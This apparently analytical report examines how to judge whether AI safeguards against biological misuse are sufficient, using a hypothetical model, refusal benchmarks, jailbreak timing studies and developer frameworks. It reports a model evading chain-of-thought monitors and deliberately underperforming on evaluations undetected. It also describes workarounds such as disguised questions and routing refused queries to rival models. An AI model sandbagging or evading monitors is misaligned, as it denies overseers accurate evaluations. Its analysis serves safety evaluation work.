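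Displacement also matters when every rival is careful. Suppose ten companies each release a model like Alder, each with safeguards that 10% of attackers get past. If attackers try all ten, and their chances with each are independent, 65% of them get help from at least one and the yearly risk is 2.3%. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 0.08. Each later company could truthfully report that its marginal risk is smaller than the previous company's, even as the total risk more than doubles.

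**Size of harm.** Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would reduce the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker used. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND researchers also regard preparedness as a deterrent, since people have less reason to attempt an attack that is likely to fail. If preparedness halved the damage from every attack, the expected harm would halve with or without Alder's release, but releasing Alder would still raise it by a fifth. The company could count preparedness in favour of the release only if the release itself improved preparedness, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines.

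### The arithmetic of layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Suppose Alder has three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, a dangerous request gets past all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a request that gets past the first layer may be unusual in a way that also helps it past the others. If such a request gets past each later layer half the time, 2.5% get through all three (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 25 times as many.

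Safeguards can share a weakness when they examine the same thing in the same way. If an attacker disguises a question about a virus as a question about yogurt cultures, the question may get past both a model trained to refuse and a classifier built from a similar model.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same harmful actions, using 560 that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Adding the rules to a judge worked better than adding a second judge, even though the rules missed more on their own, because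 they failed on different cases.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers. Alder's three layers are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, because 0.1 to the power of 1.6 is about 2.5%. Improving one layer may also fail to improve the whole set. In Yang's study, extra rules cut the rule list's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. None of the actions in that study came from an attacker adapting to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did use adaptive attacks, and found that estimates from layers tested separately understated how often attacks got past the complete set.

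Even a very low miss rate may not be enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt to get a dangerous answer independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a miss rate of 2.5%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts.

Safeguards are therefore stronger when their layers fail independently, but an attacker who tries repeatedly also benefits when the attempts are independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a question that always fails, while one who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than calculated. Limiting attempts can matter as much as improving a classifier. If the company bans an account after 20 attempts and the attacker cannot open another, the chance of success at a 0.1% miss rate falls from 63% to about 2%.

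Some safeguards can operate outside the company. In an interview published by RAND (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author on RAND's report, describes nine measures meant to detect, disrupt or deter an attack at different stages, because no single measure is "bulletproof". A clever prompt can't bypass controls on laboratory materials. But they are not fully independent of the model, since Guerra also worries that AI could help people get around biosecurity controls. One successful jailbreak could then weaken both the model's own safeguards and the controls outside the company.

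### The safety case

A developer needs a way to combine estimates of attempts, evasion, success and harm into one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability and so falls below the capability threshold. Once the model has that ability, the developer needs a control case, in which it argues that the safeguards are sufficient to keep the risk tolerably low.

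Joshua Clymer and colleagues work through a control case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Experts first write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer tests account bans separately. It tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account.

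The developer uses these times to calculate the yearly risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has spent time t. The developer calculates R with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one, and with a protected one, which gives the same three levels of risk as in the Alder example.

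In this model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would spend ten weeks on the project if Alder had no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes five more weeks, he reaches the same chance of success after fifteen weeks, unless he gives up first. A five-week delay does little against someone willing to spend a year. If he could find a universal jailbreak in a day, he would have almost the same chance of success at almost the same time as he would without safeguards.

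The developer keeps testing after release, since it has promised to correct the deployment within a month if the risk becomes excessive. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold T, because attackers needed time to use the model's help.

According to the paper, some of the model's assumptions are false, but all of them "can be made conservative", meaning that the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. One weak assumption is that neither the release nor the simulated jailbreak changes the rate of attempts, although a widely shared jailbreak might well encourage more people to try. Assuming 200 attempts a year instead of 100 would be conservative, but it would also double the estimated risk from a protected Alder to 2.4%. A developer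 that does this for every assumption may end up rejecting safe releases, which Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf".

The estimate also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. But AI might help someone design a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature, which is one of Guerra's concerns. D would then be larger with Alder than without it, and delaying attackers would not correct the estimate.

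The case also covers only novices with less than $30,000. The claim that no other pathway matters relies on expert assessment of capability tests. That claim would be hard to defend for Alder if trained teams could also benefit, and Anthropic's reports of apparently state-linked misuse suggest they might. A team with a laboratory and a large budget might keep trying until it got past safeguards that would make a lone novice give up.

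The model also assumes that attackers ask a protected assistant the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one. A real attacker could ask Alder the harmless questions and a rival's model the dangerous ones. The two models together might then give more help than either would alone. Williams and colleagues also raise this possibility.

The one-month response is adequate only for slow attacks. A novice growing a virus may need months, but someone using a model to break into computers might need only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet cover fast threats. The approach also could not cover a model with published weights.

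Many of the remaining claims rest on expert judgement, including that the harmful requests are representative and that the estimates are conservative. The calculation can therefore look more objective than it is, and Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its main value is that a critic of the release can say which assumption is wrong and work out how much it matters. Critics have nothing comparable to check if a system card only describes the safeguards as "robust".

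### When a more capable model weakens its own safeguards

In all these examples, a human is trying to defeat the safeguards, and adding safeguards does not change what Alder can do. Capability and safeguards are less clearly separate for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The safeguards then have to constrain the model itself, so improving its abilities can make them less effective. In the formula above, g would depend on the model's capability.

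One such safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

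These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could reflect behaviour that the system no longer detects.

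A better-aligned model can still cause more undetected harm. Suppose an older model attempts harm in 200 of every million tasks and the monitor misses 10% of the attempts, leaving 20 undetected. A newer model makes only 100 attempts, but the monitor misses 30% of them, leaving 30. A company would think the newer model was safer if it looked only at alignment, and would miss that the model attempts harm half as often if it looked only at monitoring. OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, so it needs to know how often both fail on the same task.

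Architecture, as well as greater capability, may make models harder to monitor. Astra uses an architecture called a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would take this technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They were less concerned that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. The cause matters because a company can choose a different architecture, whereas a problem caused by capability may return with every better model.

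The example safety case also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will after release, partly because language models in early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Astra's undetected underperformance makes that assumption harder to apply to newer models, although it does not show that Astra would fake good behaviour without instruction. Before relying on a monitor's old miss rate, a developer would need to measure it again on the new model, using tests that the model cannot easily recognise.

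## What does the evidence on safeguards show?

Nobody has measured how much harm a safeguard package prevents, so the available evidence is indirect. The least direct measure is the refusal rate, which is how often a model declines dangerous questions. The time an expert needs to defeat the safeguards is more direct, and records of what people did when they tried to misuse a model are the most direct. Nearly all of this evidence concerns g, the share of attackers who get help despite the safeguards, and very little concerns how many people try or what they do after a refusal.

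*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, finds that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Current evaluations mostly test the model and its filters, and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI recommends separately assessing each way a company offers a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

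### Asking a dangerous question directly

The biosecurity group SecureBio has built a detailed test of refusals in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts, which 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand and sorted into three tiers of risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of extremely dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. A model should refuse these.
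- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. A model should refuse these for the general public but could answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including some that sound dangerous. A model should always answer these.

The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A panel of three smaller models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Across the two dangerous tiers combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate among models with published weights was 47.1%. Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98% of them.

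A model's high overall score can hide weak safeguards on a single theme. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. An attacker who needed help only with that theme would have met very few refusals, whatever the model's overall score.

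BioTIER tests plain questions, asked once and in English. It does not test disguised questions or long conversations, and it does not check whether answers are correct. Marshall and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on access to information, because some answers will be wrong or useless. That bound applies only to people who ask directly, since a jailbreak could get answers to the same questions from a model that refuses 96% of them when they are asked plainly.

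Someone whom Claude turns away can almost always get some answer from a single permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. How much that weakens Claude's safeguards depends on how good the other models' answers are, which BioTIER does not measure.

### Refusals that change after release

A system card describes safeguards at about the time of launch. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first tests, and found that three had changed considerably. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes, found through the regular testing that the group has since begun.

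| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight increase |
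| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, nearly all came from a separate system that blocked the exchange, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to system-level blocks. A claim that GPT-5.5's safeguards were sufficient, if sound in May, might therefore not have been sound in July, although the model had the same name.

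After the change to Opus 5.5, the model answered many more harmless questions and refused almost as many dangerous ones as before. Anthropic says it has been reducing its classifiers' false alarms. But a looser classifier might still refuse every plainly worded dangerous question while letting through more disguised ones, and BioTIER would not detect the difference. Anthropic would need to repeat its red-teaming to find out whether this had happened.

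### How long safeguards hold against an expert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with leading developers to test their models, has its staff try to bypass the models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

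The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and found that the later system's biological safeguards took an expert about forty times as long to defeat. The earlier system's safeguards took ten minutes to defeat using a weakness that was already public, and the expert then got answers to 98% of the harmful requests. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which still worked 89% of the time. A comparison of two systems does not establish a trend across the industry.

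Progress on safeguards has been uneven. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a model takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that a model's capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks. Developers therefore cannot expect a more capable model to be harder to jailbreak unless they also invest in its safeguards.

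The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, which is the main reason to find the result encouraging. But the figure measures only the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, and novices can copy one that someone else has found. To estimate g from it, a developer would also need to know how fast jailbreaks spread and how fast it can close them.

The institute adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance does not test whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

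### Classifiers and the people paid to beat them

Anthropic has published two papers on the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers the original system, used a scoring guide to decide whether an attack had succeeded. An answer counted only if it covered a minimum number of the topics expected in a full answer, and graders also considered whether it offered concrete steps. This definition of safeguard failure is stricter than BioTIER's and arguably better, since a vague paragraph about viruses doesn't help an attacker. But a grader working from a list of topics cannot tell whether the steps would work in a laboratory.

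*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system through human red-teaming, including a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. It reports the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries and the mean hours needed to find one. The version that Anthropic considers ready for general use was the most robust of the four and used the least compute. This version screens every exchange with a quick check of the model's internal signals and uses a slower, more thorough classifier as a second stage.

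Dividing by the number of queries makes the comparison fairer, because five weaknesses found in a thousand queries are much more worrying than five in a million. Some bounty participants were probably doing ordinary work, so Anthropic counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Including everyone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. The calculation adjusts for the effort put into attacking each version but not for skill, and the hunters who tested one version may have been better than those who tested another.

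A bounty also draws reports only from people who would rather be paid for a jailbreak than use it. Someone who seriously wants a weapon has a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

The paper also reports how often each version refused ordinary users in its first week of deployment. A low rate shows that the classifier rarely refuses these users, but it is almost no evidence of protection, because attackers make up a tiny share of traffic. If a classifier blocks one conversation in a thousand, those blocks might include every attacker or none of them.

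These gaps may explain why the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, is cautious. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the available safeguards but makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a red team attacks Alder 300 times and never gets a dangerous answer. The true success rate need not be zero, since the team may have been unlucky. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

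(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution, which is the 95% upper bound, is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 failures and no successes, the bound is 1%, so the developer can say that an attempt probably succeeds no more than once in a hundred. To claim one in a thousand, it would need 3,000 failures. A single success among the 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

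The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If ten people each try 30 variations on one idea, the evidence is closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the bound is about 26%. A bound on attempts also doesn't limit the share of attackers who succeed, because attackers can try repeatedly. To limit that share, a developer has to count attackers instead. If 30 people each try for a month and all fail, up to about 10% of similar attackers might still get through.

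"Similar" is the hardest condition to meet. However large the red team is, the bound applies only to people with the same skill, time and motivation as the testers. Ten thousand failures by paid contractors who stop after an afternoon would give a bound of only 0.03%, but that bound would not apply to an expert who keeps going for seven hours.

### Models with published weights

RAND found that safeguards on published models are trivial and cheap to remove. Steph Guerra, who led the study, says that many capable actors could do this and that the models were quite comparable in ability to frontier models. Davies estimates that published models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

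The result from Guerra's team means that refusals by a published model should count for very little in a claim that its safeguards are sufficient. Guerra does not conclude that these models let people build weapons.

Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test of this approach on models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the intended abilities effectively and selectively, but further training could sometimes restore them. Developers seldom check for such problems before publishing weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of models and found that most met none of the four evaluation practices they propose and only one met all four.

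### Monitoring, bans and the five biological cases

Once a model is in use, the developer can monitor for misuse and ban those responsible. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. These bans show that monitoring catches some malicious users, but their number doesn't measure how many went undetected. It would also rise if either misuse became more common or detection improved.

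Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most direct public evidence of how safeguards affect people doing dangerous biology. It describes five cases, all involving users who had bypassed the company's geographic restrictions on Claude.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A classifier blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
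| Adapting highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Nothing; Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Building an atlas of venom toxins and a system to optimise them | Very little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Very little |

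Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. All five projects could also have led to medicines, vaccines or basic knowledge, and the venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and other drugs.

In the chikungunya case, the research continued after the block, though the case would have looked like a complete success if Anthropic had counted only blocked requests. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the research results.

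In the bird flu case, the safeguards probably reduced the help available to the researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, well short of what its more capable models could have given. The two models refused only 28.1% and 41.1% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, while most of Anthropic's larger models refused more than 90%. Putting strong safeguards only on the most capable models seems to have worked roughly as intended here. The approach depends on the other models remaining too weak to provide serious help.

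Anthropic says it built its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, so by design they did not block the toxin projects. Measuring how often the classifiers block novices' questions would therefore not have revealed this gap. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell harmful from beneficial purposes in such technical work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

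Five selected cases cannot be used to estimate a rate. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count gives some idea of how many suspicious projects a search finds, but not of how many it misses. Guerra argues that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state programme by themselves. The five cases are consistent with the claim about state programmes, but they don't test the claim about lone actors because every user was a working scientist.

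### Trials with safeguards on and off

Researchers could measure how safeguards affect a person's chances of success by randomly assigning volunteers to use the internet alone, a model without safeguards, or the same model with them. Evaluators already make a similar comparison without volunteers. SecureBio, for example, tests versions close to the released product and also asks developers for versions without safety filters. But the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study all used models with safeguards, so nobody knows how much better they would have done without the safeguards.

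A trial of safeguards needs a task that triggers them. Harmless laboratory exercises usually don't, and giving volunteers dangerous ones would be unethical. A developer could instead train a copy of its classifier to treat a harmless virus as forbidden, then pay volunteers to get the model's help with that virus. This would test the type of safeguard, but the version in use might perform differently.

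Tests of safeguards could have volunteers write plans instead of working in a laboratory, which would be cheaper and safer. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). That effect should be large enough for a study to detect whether safeguards reduce it.

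Sample size is a harder problem. In the earlier example, 5% of novices succeeded with the internet, 20% with an unprotected Alder and 8% with a protected one. Researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the safeguards' effect, the fall from 20% to 8%. They would need more than 1,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the remaining uplift, the rise from 5% to 8%. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total. A trial could therefore be large enough to show that safeguards help but far too small to show that they help enough to support a sufficiency claim.

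If researchers also let the protected group use rival models, the trial would include some displacement. It would still leave out deterrence, because volunteers don't risk a police investigation.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Developers change their safeguards often, usually for all users at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a safeguard's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If a developer instead applied a new classifier to randomly chosen groups of accounts on different dates, it could estimate the classifier's effect by comparing those groups with the ones that did not have it yet.

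Suppose dangerous answers fall from 40 to 10 per million conversations in the groups that have the new classifier, and from 40 to 30 in those still waiting. The classifier reduced dangerous answers by 20 per million, and the other 10 would have disappeared without it. The company must count dangerous answers the same way in every group, by having separate reviewers check a sample of conversations. If the new classifier did the counting, it would miss the answers it failed to block.

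This design uses real users, including attackers, so it can show whether blocked people rephrase the question, give up or leave, but it cannot measure what they do on a rival's model. Attackers with several accounts may also find the ones without the classifier and use those, which would make the safeguard look more effective than it will be when every account has it.

Delaying a safeguard that a company believes in is hard to justify when the danger is a biological weapon. A randomized rollout is easier to defend when it tests an additional layer while everyone keeps the existing safeguards, or when a company wants to loosen a classifier. Anthropic could have learned more from its change to Opus 5.5 by first making it for a random tenth of accounts and checking whether more disguised dangerous questions got answered.

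### Test accounts that the monitors do not know about

A company can test its monitoring by planting accounts whose owners behave like attackers, without telling the people who look for misuse. It can then directly measure what share of these accounts the monitors catch and how long they take, which it cannot do by counting bans.

Planted accounts also make the bans easier to interpret. If Alder's developer catches 40% of the planted accounts and bans 50 attackers' accounts in a year, there were probably about 125 attackers' accounts, of which 75 escaped. This estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which is doubtful, because those who hide best are the least likely to resemble what the testers imagined. The 3/n rule applies here too. If the monitors catch all 60 of 60 planted accounts, they might still miss up to 5% of similar ones.

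The ethical problems are modest. The testers need to handle any dangerous answers they obtain securely, and the company has to make sure that nobody reports a planted account to the police. The design measures detection but not what a banned person does next. In the chikungunya case, the banned person returned within days.

### Harms common enough to count

Fraud and computer crime are common enough for researchers to count victims, not just blocked requests. If losses from one kind of scam fell after developers introduced a safeguard against it, but losses from similar scams it didn't cover did not fall, that would be evidence that the safeguard reduced harm, and the measured effect would include displacement and deterrence. The evidence would be stronger if countries or companies introduced the safeguard at different times. Researchers would need data from banks, the police and several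 AI companies, much of it private, and they would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects crime.

The larger problem is that the result may not carry over to biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that biological safeguards are far harder to defeat than others, which is a reason to expect a different effect. Attackers also differ, since a fraudster blocked nine times out of ten may send ten times as many messages, whereas someone growing a virus may need one long, coherent plan.

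Attempts to buy dangerous DNA might be a measure closer to biology. A bioengineer writing for War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that synthetic DNA is the only item an attacker would buy that is specific to a particular virus. Suspicious orders that suppliers refuse are near misses, and researchers could compare their number before and after a change in safeguards, though there may be too few to show a pattern. The same writer doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would prevent much biological harm, because the pivotal tools for designing viruses are specialised biology models. If he is right, even a perfect classifier on Alder would have a small effect, and refused DNA orders are one of the few measures that might reveal it.

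### Deciding without seeing a catastrophe

None of these designs measures the effect of safeguards on catastrophes. The attacks that would cause them are too rare for any experiment to count, so that effect will remain a matter of opinion. But a release decision only requires the company to know whether the risk is above or below a limit, and a range of possible values is sometimes enough for that.

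Suppose nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack each year, but all the experts Alder's developer consults accept that it is at most 300 and that full help from Alder would raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The red team's 30 clean results are consistent with up to 10% of attackers getting past the safeguards. Releasing Alder would then add at most 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack (300 × 0.10 × 0.0005 = 0.015).

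A company that would accept an increase of 2 points could release Alder without settling any of the three numbers. A company that would accept only 0.5 points would first need evidence that at most 3.3% of attackers could get through. By the 3/n rule, about 90 independent testers would have to try and fail, which would be expensive but possible.

The calculation assumes that the testers resemble real attackers and that releasing Alder does not inspire new people to attempt attacks. A critic who expects half of all attackers to copy a jailbreak from the internet can replace 10% with 50% and get 7.5 points. The two sides can then study how jailbreaks spread. A company could choose convenient assumptions once it knows the results, so before testing it should write down its assumptions and the findings that would make it withdraw the model.

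Such ranges are often too wide to settle anything. Staged access, in which a company admits a small group of users before everyone else, limits the harm while the company learns more. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic's early release of a model to selected companies and agencies with giving defenders time to find and fix weak points in their computer systems, but calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice. But a first stage without reported misuse is weak evidence about attackers, because the n in 3/n counts people who tried to misuse the model, and that number may be zero among a few hundred vetted scientists.

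If a model's weights are published, attackers can remove its safeguards cheaply, so the developer should assume that every attacker gets the model's full help. The calculation then does not require a red team. In the example, this assumption raises the upper limit on the added risk from 1.5 points to 15, and testing the original safeguards more thoroughly would not lower it.

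## Where do developers' frameworks separate the two judgements, and where do they blur them?

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both treat the two judgements as separate steps, with different evidence for each. Both describe what a model would have to be able to do to cross a capability threshold, but neither states how much risk the company would accept after safeguards are applied. Some clauses also blur the two judgements by letting a company judge its safeguards sufficient using evidence about something else, such as a test score or what a competitor has done.

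### Google DeepMind's separate assessments

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, Google first assesses inherent risk by testing the model's abilities against its capability thresholds. If the model has reached one, Google adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It then makes a "risk acceptance determination", deciding whether the risk is low enough to go ahead.

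To release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google must find that it has reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level. This increase is a causal effect, the difference in likelihood between releasing the model and not releasing it. In the earlier example, it is the rise in yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.2% when Alder's developer releases the protected model. Google's evidence may include red-teaming, how widely it will offer the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A model that has reached a critical capability level also needs a safety case.

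Google's framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the people involved, so an outsider cannot tell who would stop a release.

The thresholds include some of what the later steps are supposed to assess. A model reaches Google's biological threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply that definition literally, Google would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as how much the model helps them.

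The baseline also changes between steps. Google defines the biological threshold relative to a world without generative AI, but when it assesses residual risk, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do and how well those models are protected. Alder could therefore cross the threshold because it adds a great deal to a world without generative AI, and its residual risk could still be acceptable because it adds little to a world that already has a similar model. Both findings could be correct, but a reader told only that the risk is "acceptable" would not know which comparison Google made.

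A model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. No test before a model's first use could show that it has done this. Google would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model, and capability thresholds are supposed to avoid causal questions of this kind.

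Google can skip the capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, when it judges that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is sound, because a company that has assumed the worst about a model's abilities doesn't need to measure them. More questionably, Google also deems the risk acceptable without assessing any safeguards if the capability assessment finds that a model has reached no threshold.

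### OpenAI's change of method

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set out how the company would track and protect against catastrophic risks. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each risk category, before and after adding safeguards, and could release a model only if its "post-mitigation" score was medium or below. Release therefore depended on how the model performed on tests of dangerous capabilities with its safeguards in place.

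OpenAI dropped that rule in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025. In the change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and explains that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. It now decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold based on a version that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately.

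Each judgement now has its own document. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and anything that might affect their interpretation. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for more research first, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguards that address each one, how well they work and how much risk remains.

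OpenAI's advisory group uses both reports to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. The company's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as having stronger requirements on this point. A critic who tracks AI companies' safety practices, writing as ailabwatch, disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic found the new structure more sensible and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together,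 but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. One complaint was that the sections on safeguards barely address the level of assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

That criticism seems right about the framework's text, because two advisory groups could read the same Safeguards Report, reach opposite conclusions about release and both comply.

### Thresholds for safeguards

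OpenAI does have a more specific standard than "sufficiently minimize". For each safeguard, it chooses a measure of how well the safeguard works and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard should meet. Possible measures include the resources a red team needs to get past it, the time the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, and the number of accounts testers can open without detection.

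OpenAI's efficacy thresholds keep evidence about safeguards separate from evidence about capability. They are also a better test of whether safeguards are sufficient than a capability score, since a red team actively tries to defeat the safeguards. But OpenAI publishes no values for these thresholds in its framework. It commits to setting the passing scores for its automated capability tests in advance, but makes no equally explicit commitment for efficacy thresholds. A company that set the threshold after seeing the results could choose one that its safeguard had already met.

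Even a threshold fixed in advance is useful only to the extent that meeting it reduces harm. Suppose Alder's developer promises to patch any known jailbreak within 24 hours and always does so. Whether that is fast enough depends on how many attackers would copy the jailbreak in a day and what they would do with the answers. The developer also has to consider how safeguards could fail together, because three safeguards that each meet their own threshold could still share a weakness. OpenAI's framework requires the Safeguards Report to include an assessment of the overall residual risk. That assessment could cover shared weaknesses and the harm that remains, but the framework doesn't specify how to analyze them.

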